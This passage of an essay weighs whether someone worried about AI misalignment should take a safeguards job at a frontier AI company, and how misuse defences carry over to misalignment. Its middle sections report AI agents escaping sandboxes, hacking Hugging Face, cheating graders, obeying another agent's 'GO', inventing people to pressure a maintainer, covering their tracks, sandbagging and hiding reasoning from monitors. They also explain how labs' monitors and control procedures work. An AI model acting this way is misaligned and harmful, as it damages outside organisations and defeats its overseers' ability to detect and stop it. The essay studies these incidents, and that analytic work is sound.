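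The post does not support neglecting safeguards on a company's own service. Its author recommends strong safeguards for closed models, including classifiers like Anthropic's. The author also declines to campaign for open release, which would impose "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. The benefits described in the post come from access to the models and awareness of their abilities, and neither requires an attack. The author adds that open release would be much less valuable if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

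Attacks could also make governments respond worse. A commenter on the post suggested that COVID-19 had made society "dumber and more reactive" and wondered whether a surge in bioterrorism would do the same at a critical time. The author worries that a few early attacks with heavy media coverage could inspire imitators, as mass shootings do in the United States.

Even a competent government might regulate the wrong thing. After an epidemic, it would probably start by addressing its causes, for instance by checking who orders dangerous DNA and requiring better classifiers. It might then conclude that AI was now safe. By Dai's reasoning, such rules would deal with the problem everyone understands and leave the obscure ones unsolved. Licences or controls on computing power could reduce both kinds of risk, but a frightened public wouldn't necessarily ask for them.

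Testing what a model can do can also show that it is dangerous, with less harm to people. Test results were enough for Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview and for the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5. They were also reportedly enough for OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Tests may still persuade people less than real incidents do. OpenAI's August pause in training followed an actual break-in at Hugging Face. The controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days and ended once Anthropic added a classifier, which fits Dai's argument. It is hard to tell from so few cases whether a real attack would have led to anything more lasting.

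People in safeguards jobs produce some of this evidence. A commenter under Dai's post pointed out that research on resisting jailbreaks doesn't necessarily lead to earlier deployment, because if the defences keep failing, the results support a more cautious policy. The failures can affect policy only if policymakers hear about them, so a pessimist considering the job should ask whether the company will let its staff publish them.

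## What carries over to misaligned models

A pessimist could accept that preventing misuse does little for the long-run future and still take a safeguards job, because some of the same work might protect people from misaligned models. One commenter under *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* called this the main case for working on safeguards, citing both the methods and the policies that the work might help to spread. The commenter had no strong view on how much one more hire would add, but thought the carry-over could reasonably be comparable to that of fairly thoughtful work on Anthropic's alignment science team, especially for someone who chose projects with misalignment in mind.

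In the two-risk formula, for a pessimist who put misalignment risk at 0.9, a one-point cut in misalignment risk was worth 9.5 times as much as a one-point cut in misuse risk. So if a safeguard cuts misuse risk by one point and misalignment risk by about a tenth of a point, half of its long-run value to the pessimist comes from carry-over. For someone who puts misalignment risk at 0.2, the carry-over would have to be about eight times as large to make up half the value.

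### Where the two problems overlap

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment, though OpenAI itself lists them as separate kinds of failure in *How we think about safety and alignment*. Ngo argued that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them mainly by telling them to act on their own. An agent that a criminal has sent to break into a bank will then do much the same things as an agent that breaks in for its own reasons.

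He concluded that anyone who tries hard to prevent misuse will end up doing much of the technical work needed to prevent misalignment. The table gives his main examples.

| Preventing misuse | Preventing misalignment | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what users do with a model | Monitoring what the model does | Much of the same infrastructure |
| Finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model | Finding out whether a model will behave well for a while and then switch to a different plan | Some inputs radically change the model's behaviour |
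| Stopping jailbreaks | Stopping one model from sending another a message that leads it to do harm | An input leads a model to do something bad |

The argument is strongest for harmful actions taken by an agent. It is weaker when the harm comes from giving a person dangerous information, such as a recipe for poison, because a misaligned model that already knows the recipe doesn't need to ask for it.

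Ngo also wanted governments to worry about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, regardless of who leads them. But who leads them affects which defences work. *Buck's Shortform* points out that limits on users don't restrain the head of the AI company.

### What carries over most and least

Detecting harmful actions carries over well. A monitor that looks for an agent stealing passwords or deleting logs can flag these actions whether or not a customer ordered them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by GPT-6 Astra, "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". It also monitors for misalignment whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers.

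Incident investigation also carries over. A threat investigator works out what a group of accounts did by connecting many small events that looked harmless separately, and a group of AI agents leaves the same kind of evidence. An investigator's knowledge of dark-web forums and criminal motives is less useful when no criminal is involved.

Testing under attack also carries over, since a model can play the attacker. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded while carrying out sabotage it had been asked to do. It could also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, without the monitors noticing. A monitor that passes this kind of test is less reassuring than one that withstands human red-teamers, because a person who is paid for each jailbreak will try hard to find one, while a misaligned model might hold back.

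Refusal training partly carries over. A model that has learned to refuse harmful tasks may also refuse when another agent proposes one. But some of the training depends on who is asking. For example, OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk. This has no effect when the model acts without a user's request.

Topic filters on customers' questions carry over least. A biology classifier stops people from getting dangerous knowledge from the model, but a misaligned model already has that knowledge. The steps it would take to copy itself or weaken its monitoring might look like ordinary programming, not biology. A filter could still help in the narrow case where the model needed a human to do its laboratory work and tried to instruct that person through the filtered service.

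Skill in building misuse filters carries over better than the filters themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own agents. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. Anthropic's probe and second-stage classifier screen customers' requests in basically the same way. An engineer who has trained one such system and kept its false alarms down could probably help build the other. Anthropic expected its Safeguards Research Team to gain this kind of experience by putting safety techniques into live products.

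### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release could find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block such work for customers. It put the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access and intended them to work separately.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents left messages for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages, and exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. Some inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they used exposed login credentials and further flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and downloaded four private code repositories.

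Nobody had asked the agents to do this, so it was misalignment, although they were only trying to pass a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already got the right answer by cheating. Many carried on because they wrongly thought the grader would also check how they had found it.

One exchange closely matches Ngo's comparison between jailbreaks and messages from other models. An agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Work on defences against prompt injection is therefore also work on this problem. Some agents did refuse to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

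OpenAI later checked how the protections it uses elsewhere would have coped:

| Protection | Active during the test? | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | No | Would have flagged the agents' high-risk answers as unsafe |
| The instructions and software that surround the model in OpenAI's products | No | Can cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold, in preliminary tests |
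| A second model that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them | No | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | No | Would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach |
| Sandbox | Yes | Agents got around it by exploiting unknown flaws |

The result for the classifiers is less impressive than it looks because the test consisted of writing exploits. A classifier that blocks exploits would also have flagged agents that were doing exactly what OpenAI had asked, and would have prevented the break-in by making the test impossible. The reviewing model and the reasoning monitor are better evidence of carry-over because they look for actions that go beyond the task. But OpenAI had used its investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so the head start of more than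 a day may be too optimistic for an incident nobody has seen before.

Better detection would not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the same cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After agents overloaded the package service on 4 July, responders found it thoroughly compromised and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem hadn't understood what the messages meant. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

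An experienced abuse investigator might have done better, since the job is largely noticing that several minor events are connected. But someone would have had to assign that investigator to watch the company's own agents.

The models had also picked up some of these habits before the test. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they weren't supposed to use, and some earned rewards for it. A safeguard that starts working only when a model reaches customers would be too late to catch this.

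### The UK tests with classifiers off

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in the same month. It gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network to find out what the most capable models could do for an attacker, with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

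Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It tried to add malicious code to a public software project, invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public notes for other agents working on the challenge, and later agents found and used them.

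AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the agents while they worked. AISI writes that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding.

It is hard to say how often models would behave like this elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and it isn't sure when they understood that their actions were real. Impossible tasks also contributed at OpenAI. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Checking that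 a task has a solution may prevent some of this behaviour. But AISI says one Mythos 5 agent acted this way even with the instructions it needed, so bad tasks don't fully explain it.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second outside tester, like AISI, found models trying to compromise other organisations' systems in July, and that some attempts succeeded.

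For the engineer, these incidents limit how much carries over, almost regardless of how good the classifiers are. Developers and testers often turn off customer safeguards on purpose, because a test with them on would measure the safeguards as well as the model. A pessimist who expects trouble to start during training or testing should therefore count only the safeguards that operate at those stages.

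### Monitoring the company's own agents

Before the break-in, OpenAI already monitored many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the break-in happened. It has since required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and of all use of Astra with tools.

The monitors check for signs such as data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under this rule, the on-call staff who let the test continue in June would have needed a reason to do so.

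Such monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing it monitors, compared with about 1 percent for Anthropic's newest classifiers, though the two systems do different jobs and OpenAI's has to examine long sequences of actions. A company that is short of computing power will be tempted to monitor less. For someone who thinks misalignment is the main risk, an engineer who reduced the computing power this monitoring needs might therefore do more good than one who made a biology filter more accurate.

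Extending a monitor to more places can also matter more than improving it. Suppose a monitor stops 40 percent of dangerous misaligned actions wherever it runs, and a quarter of such actions happen when customers use the model while the rest happen inside the company (these numbers are invented). Running the monitor only on customer use would stop 10 percent of all such actions, and perfecting it there would raise that to 25 percent. Running the original monitor everywhere would stop 40 percent.

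Monitoring may get harder as models improve. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring. Its other tests suggest that Astra breaks security rules less often. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But if the reasoning reveals less, fewer flags are weaker evidence of less misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes that it also needs ways to check alignment that don't depend on reading the model's reasoning.

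A more capable model may be able to change what its reasoning reveals, which a criminal customer can't do just by becoming more skilled at crime. This difference is probably the biggest gap in Ngo's comparison. Monitoring methods from misuse work can catch today's careless agents, but nobody knows how long they will work on models that try to hide what they are doing.

### Testers, alarms and the power to stop

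Rules and institutions can carry over too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model whose dangerous abilities reach a "critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when the company could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability was critical, it began monitoring every use of the model as an agent for misalignment, including in training and testing. Work to measure how much a model could help an attacker can therefore trigger protections against the model itself.

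The government testers at AISI were allowed to switch off the classifiers because AISI was a trusted partner that tests for dangers such as misuse. Their tests also found models deceiving without being asked to. Without such an arrangement, that evidence might have stayed inside the companies or never been found.

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its plan for safety incidents. The procedure will specify which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it. Analysts who already decide when to escalate a customer's case could help write and apply these rules, but a classifier engineer would contribute less.

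Staff have less power over a launch than over an experiment. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group of safety leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside reviewers also face limits. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings in May and June, when staff might have prevented the break-in.

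New laws could make the role of outside assessors more secure. OpenAI has backed mandatory national safety requirements and several California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. These assessors could look for both misuse and misalignment. A third bill, on safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats, would probably help much less with misalignment. OpenAI's support doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass, and a single safeguards employee can claim very little of the credit if it does.

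### When safeguards get in researchers' way

Some safeguards could make work on misalignment harder. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Fable 5's hidden limits on frontier AI development covered requests such as help building the infrastructure to train large models. A pessimist might welcome such limits.

But the policy's critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy anti-science and anti-safety. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research while undermining everyone else's. His objection matters to a pessimist who fears the leading company most, because the limits did not slow that company down.

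Alignment researchers also train models and build experimental infrastructure, so a classifier can easily mistake their requests for attempts to build a competing product. Anthropic expected the limits to affect very little traffic, but the affected requests would come disproportionately from people who study AI. A hidden limit could also spoil their experiments. If a safety technique failed after Fable 5 helped write the code, the researcher wouldn't know whether the idea was bad or the hidden limit had made the code worse.

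Hidden limits also resemble sandbagging, which alignment researchers are trying to detect. An outside tester who found Fable 5 unexpectedly poor at AI research could not have told whether Anthropic had weakened the model's answers or the model was hiding its ability.

Anthropic soon made the limits visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its explanation that flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 and that users would be notified each time. Anthropic had chosen hidden limits partly because it could target them more narrowly, and it warned that visible ones might cause more false alarms. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. A less drastic remedy would be to exempt alignment researchers whose identity and purpose Anthropic has checked, much as it already gives selected security partners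 a model without cyber classifiers.

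## Comparing the job with the alternatives

Even if safeguards work does some good against misalignment, working on misalignment directly may do more. The commenter on *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* who saw carry-over as the main case for safeguards jobs guessed that people worried about misalignment should by default prefer Anthropic's alignment science team or other work aimed directly at the problem. The commenter made exceptions for people with a strong comparative advantage in safeguards or a particularly exciting project that bears on misalignment.

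Someone has a comparative advantage in safeguards if they give up less than other people would by working on them. A virologist who can't do alignment research gives up no alignment work by joining a safeguards team, while a gifted alignment researcher gives up a lot, even if they would be the best classifier engineer on the team.

Orr, who was hiring for the team, didn't dispute the default. He said he fully endorsed working on alignment, and his case for safeguards depended on other companies copying Anthropic's. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, has since suggested in a letter to former colleagues that Anthropic's example may have little effect on rivals unless the companies trust and cooperate with one another, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*.

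*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a more general article by 80,000 Hours, says that a job at a leading AI company is the best option for some readers, but that some of these jobs may be extremely harmful. It favours jobs aimed at particular risks, such as alignment research, threat modelling, information security, and designing processes for releasing models safely. It advises readers to avoid most other jobs, from sales to building more powerful models, unless they trust the company's leadership a great deal.

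That list doesn't name safeguards jobs, but several of them involve threat modelling or release processes. 80,000 Hours also suggests avoiding work that mainly speeds up the arrival of transformative AI. A classifier engineer mostly works on models the company has already trained, which probably speeds up AI progress less than training larger ones, though better products attract investment. The advice is getting old, since 80,000 Hours last revised it substantially in August 2024, well before Anthropic and OpenAI began holding back models because of their hacking abilities. 80,000 Hours also discloses that a cofounder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns Anthropic shares.

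### The case against working at any frontier company

Some pessimists would turn down a job on either the safeguards team or the alignment team, because they think nobody should help these companies. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that engineers are making AI systems more complex and connected faster than safety researchers can learn to contain them. Safety techniques also make the products easier to sell, and a serious-looking safety team helps a company recruit idealistic researchers and lobby politicians. Managers can reassign safety staff when competition gets tougher.

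The points about sales and reputation apply at least as strongly to safeguards as to alignment research, since a company can advertise that it blocks requests about bioweapons. A commenter asked Remmelt whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Remmelt would support employees who narrowed the range of uses a system is built for, but preferred that companies not hire people for nearly ceremonial roles. The commenter thought even a ceremonial role could be useful, because a worried employee can keep track of what the company is doing, have lunch with the people building the models, and report reckless behaviour. Remmelt answered that the disagreement depended on whether employees would really blow the whistle. Staff from 80,000 Hours replied that even some non-safety jobs at these companies could be a reader's best next step.

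Carlsmith, the philosopher whose move to Anthropic prompted Wei Dai's argument, took the job even though he thinks there is a double-digit chance that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He also thinks a wiser world would not let any of them build superintelligence with what people know today. His guess is that Anthropic is good for the world overall, but he is less sure of this than he would like. He doesn't think the decision to work there depends on whether that guess is right, because someone can do good inside a harmful organisation if their own work helps enough.

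In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) says he quit in late August 2026 and would soon join the outside evaluator METR. He argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and he thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in partly through luck.

Carlsmith and Benton seem to disagree more about where one more person can reduce the danger than about the danger itself. Where the engineer can reduce it depends partly on who would otherwise do each job.

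### What the next hire would have done

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, other surgeons would probably have performed many of those operations, so the surgeon's real contribution is smaller than 100 lives. Similarly, a safeguards engineer's contribution is the difference between what happens with them in the job and what would have happened at the company without them.

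80,000 Hours used to suggest that this difference was typically near zero, and has apologised for doing so. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. If it does, the runner-up may be much worse at the job. Let *e* be the chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, and *d* the share of the new hire's work that the runner-up would not have managed. The new hire then contributes this share of the job's full output:

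e + (1 − e) × d

The table applies the formula to four situations, with invented values.

| Situation | Chance the post stays empty (e) | Work the runner-up wouldn't manage (d) | Share the new hire contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post with many good applicants | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| A company hiring fast, with some posts left unfilled | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| A shortage of specialists | 60% | 50% | 80% |
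| A company that hires everyone good enough | 100% | Doesn't matter | 100% |

80,000 Hours takes high salaries and fast hiring as signs that AI companies are short of talent, which would put safeguards jobs in the lower rows. But Orr's hiring post didn't require specific safety experience, so many machine-learning engineers could have applied, and Anthropic found more staff internally when it needed them for Fable 5. Far fewer people understand both dangerous viruses and how to test a model's knowledge of them. A classifier engineer therefore probably belongs in the second row and a biosecurity specialist in the third.

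The discount for what a runner-up would have done applies to the job's harms as well as its benefits. If the runner-up would have done 80 percent of the work, the company would have got most of the speedup in its release, and most of the reduction in misuse, without the candidate. Candidates can't claim the whole benefit and then dismiss the earlier release because someone else would have caused it. 80,000 Hours also objects to that excuse on moral grounds, since shooting someone is still wrong even if a hitman is about to do it.

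Replaceability affects the alternatives as well. An alignment team may also have a strong second-choice candidate. A government institute such as AISI can't match the companies' salaries and may have more trouble filling a post, so a good candidate could add more there.

A pessimist may also do the job differently from the runner-up. In the discussion *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, one participant argues that a programmer makes no difference if someone else could have done the job equally well, unless the other candidates would not have taken the initiative to automate their colleagues' work. On a safeguards team, the runner-up might build the same biology filter but never ask whether its methods could be used to monitor the company's own agents. Most of what the pessimist adds would then be carry-over from misuse work to misalignment work.

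The new hire also indirectly helps whatever work the runner-up does after being turned down. The runner-up might go back to alignment research or join a team building larger models, and applicants will rarely know which.

### Three candidates

The next table compares a safeguards job with the next-best job for three people. Each unit is a one-in-ten-million chance of a good long-run future, as judged by a pessimist who puts misalignment risk at 0.9 and misuse risk at 0.05. The numbers are invented, but they follow from earlier examples, in which a full extra classifier engineer added about 50 units by preventing misuse and also brought a release forward by 1.2 days. If each day of earlier release brings dangerous AI one hour closer, the earlier release subtracts about 12 units.

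The specialist contributes 80 percent of a full extra person and the other two contribute 40 percent, as in the replaceability table. The carry-over and the next-best job are separate guesses.

| Candidate | Direct benefit | Release effect | Carry-over | Total for the safeguards job | Next-best job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity specialist with no alignment skills | 40 | −10 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
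| Alignment researcher thinking of switching | 20 | −5 | 20 | 35 | 100 |
| Engineer whose monitors would also cover internal agents | 20 | −5 | 80 | 95 | 40 |

On these numbers, the specialist and the engineer should take the safeguards job, and the researcher should stay in alignment.

The specialist's answer depends most on what biosecurity work is available outside the company. 80,000 Hours lists pandemic prevention and biosecurity among its top career paths, so there may be good options. For example, someone who helps screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences can stop attackers no matter which AI model they used, or whether they used one at all. If such a job is worth more than 30, the specialist should take it.

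The release effect could also change the specialist's answer. If each day of earlier release brings dangerous AI two hours closer instead of one, the safeguards job falls to 20 and the two jobs tie. If the effect stays at one hour but misuse is ten times less likely than assumed to destroy the long-run future, the direct benefit falls from 40 to 4 and the job does net harm, at −6. The outside job falls to 2 but is still the better choice, because no model's release depends on it.

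The alignment researcher's choice depends mainly on whether the current research is worth 100. That value assumes that the research lowers misalignment risk by about one chance in 95,000 and that nobody would continue the project if the researcher left. If a colleague would do 80 percent of it anyway, its value falls to 20 and switching becomes the better choice. The researcher should therefore find out who would take over the project before looking into the details of the safeguards job.

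The engineer's answer depends on whether the company uses the monitors on its own agents. In an earlier example, three quarters of dangerous misaligned actions happened inside the company. If the monitors cover only customers, the carry-over falls from 80 to 20 and the total from 95 to 35, which is less than the 40 from the next-best job. Most of the job's value could therefore depend on a plan that the company has mentioned only in an interview.

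Donations could also tip a close decision. A candidate who earns $350,000 and donates 30 percent gives $105,000 a year, perhaps to alignment research. 80,000 Hours argues that such donations are hard to replace because so few people give that much of their income. The candidate should count only the amount beyond what they would donate in the other job, which could still be large if the alternative is a nonprofit or a government institute.

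A junior candidate might also take the job to learn. 80,000 Hours advised in 2024 that skills and contacts can matter more than direct impact early in a career. But in an interview summarised by Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could automate AI research within a few years. If he is right, new skills may be useful for only a few years, and what the job achieves in its first year or two matters more.

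### What to ask before accepting

80,000 Hours warns that a company's employees are selected for believing in its decisions, so even honest ones may give an applicant a biased picture. It recommends looking for actions that required a sacrifice instead of relying on statements. An applicant who wants to know who can stop a launch should ask when someone last did, how long the delay was, and who could have overruled the decision. If a manager can't think of a single delayed launch, that is fairly strong evidence that no one can stop one.

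The engineer should also ask what happens if the safeguards fail a test. The company might delay the launch, block a whole subject, release the model to fewer customers, or go ahead anyway. It matters whether staff set the pass mark before seeing the results, because otherwise a company in a hurry can decide that a failure was good enough.

An engineer who cares about misalignment needs to know whether the monitoring covers internal use, including training and testing. It also helps to know what share of the company's own agents it covers today, who receives the alerts at night, and whether that person can stop a run. If the company has only a plan, the engineer could ask when it will be carried out, who is responsible, and whether the work can be written into the job description.

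The company might publish the team's results, and it might also let employees publish their own. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls for a public Risk Report every three to six months that includes Anthropic's evidence, its safeguards and reviews of its past decisions. But Anthropic promises only to "work towards" comprehensive outside review of these reports. An applicant could ask whether the reports include failed tests and who can remove a result.

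Under the terms Carlsmith settled before he joined, Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. Those terms leave a lot of freedom to a philosopher with a long record of public writing, but they would leave a classifier engineer much less, since Anthropic would have to approve any report of failed tests.

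80,000 Hours suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. The answer gives a rough value for *e*, though a manager who wants to hire you has a reason to exaggerate it. Applicants should also read the terms for leaving before they sign. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry.

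### When to leave

Leaving is easier for people who prepared for it. 80,000 Hours points out that AI companies often reward staff for staying longer, and that some people stay longer than they think they should. Carlsmith plans to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving Anthropic or seeing its shares lose value. He has also said in advance that being unable to do the public writing he wants would be a strong reason to leave, and that if he concluded joining had been a mistake, he hopes he would admit it and go.

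For someone on a safeguards team, these would be good reasons to reconsider:

- The company releases a model that failed its safeguard tests, and nobody will explain why.
- The plan to monitor internal agents keeps slipping.
- Managers move the employee to product work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering applicants for risk-reducing jobs towards other roles.
- The company stops publishing the team's failures.
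- The safeguards are good enough that another year of work would add little.

One bad sign may not be enough reason to leave, because the replacement might be less worried about misalignment and raise fewer objections. An employee who leaves also takes knowledge that a new hire needs months to acquire. But these reasons can justify staying forever, so it helps to set a date to review the decision.

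Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. His letter gives only limited support for treating his departure as a warning. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes him as saying that he had achieved what he wanted to at the company. He listed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, which he had helped develop and put into production, and one of the first AI safety cases, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

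He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*, he saw this in himself, in wider society and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". NDTV (2026) notes that he gave no specifics, and he did not accuse Anthropic of weakening a safeguard, ignoring a test or rushing a launch.

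Some coverage of Sharma's resignation went further than he did. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* described him as suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) presented the pressures as being on the safety team and connected them with bioterrorism. In the passages Hindustan Times quotes, Sharma is proud of having reduced the risk of bioterrorism and lists bioweapons among several perils facing the world. He planned to explore a poetry degree rather than join a rival or a watchdog.

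His letter is still some evidence about the job, because he ran this kind of research for a year and felt pressure to compromise. An applicant could ask current members of the team whether they feel it too and what it has led them to do. There is also evidence that his work was useful. Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* reports that Ethan Perez, who leads safety work at Anthropic, told The Telegraph it had been "critical" to making Anthropic and other AI companies much safer. Perez was praising a departing colleague, so he may have been generous.

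### Two errors of reasoning

Someone comparing jobs can easily count the same benefit twice. The engineer might spend half the week on customer classifiers and half on internal monitoring, then credit the job with a full week of each. Someone could also claim that safeguards protected a model the company would have sold anyway and that they made its release possible, but both can't be true of the same release. A hire who takes credit for the team's whole output counts work that colleagues will also count as theirs.

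The other error is to adjust one's beliefs to fit a job one already has. A pessimist who joins a company will spend most days with people who are less worried, and will own shares that rise when its models sell. After a year, misalignment may seem less likely for those reasons alone. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends and intellectual influences outside the company. Carlsmith intends to stay in touch with people who hold a range of views, and he had already published many of his own views, so others can see if they change.

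New colleagues might also have good arguments. Carlsmith would not promise that his views would never move closer to those of Anthropic's staff, because he had no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. People outside the companies face similar temptations. Someone whose job is to criticise AI developers may find it hard to admit that a developer's safeguards work.

A written estimate makes the drift easier to notice. Before starting, the engineer could write down a probability for each of the two risks, a guess at how much an earlier release speeds up dangerous AI, and the evidence that would change each number. The guess about releases needs the most care. In the specialist's case, changing it from two hours per day to one turned a tie into a clear reason to take the job, and no experiment or colleague could have shown that the change was wrong.
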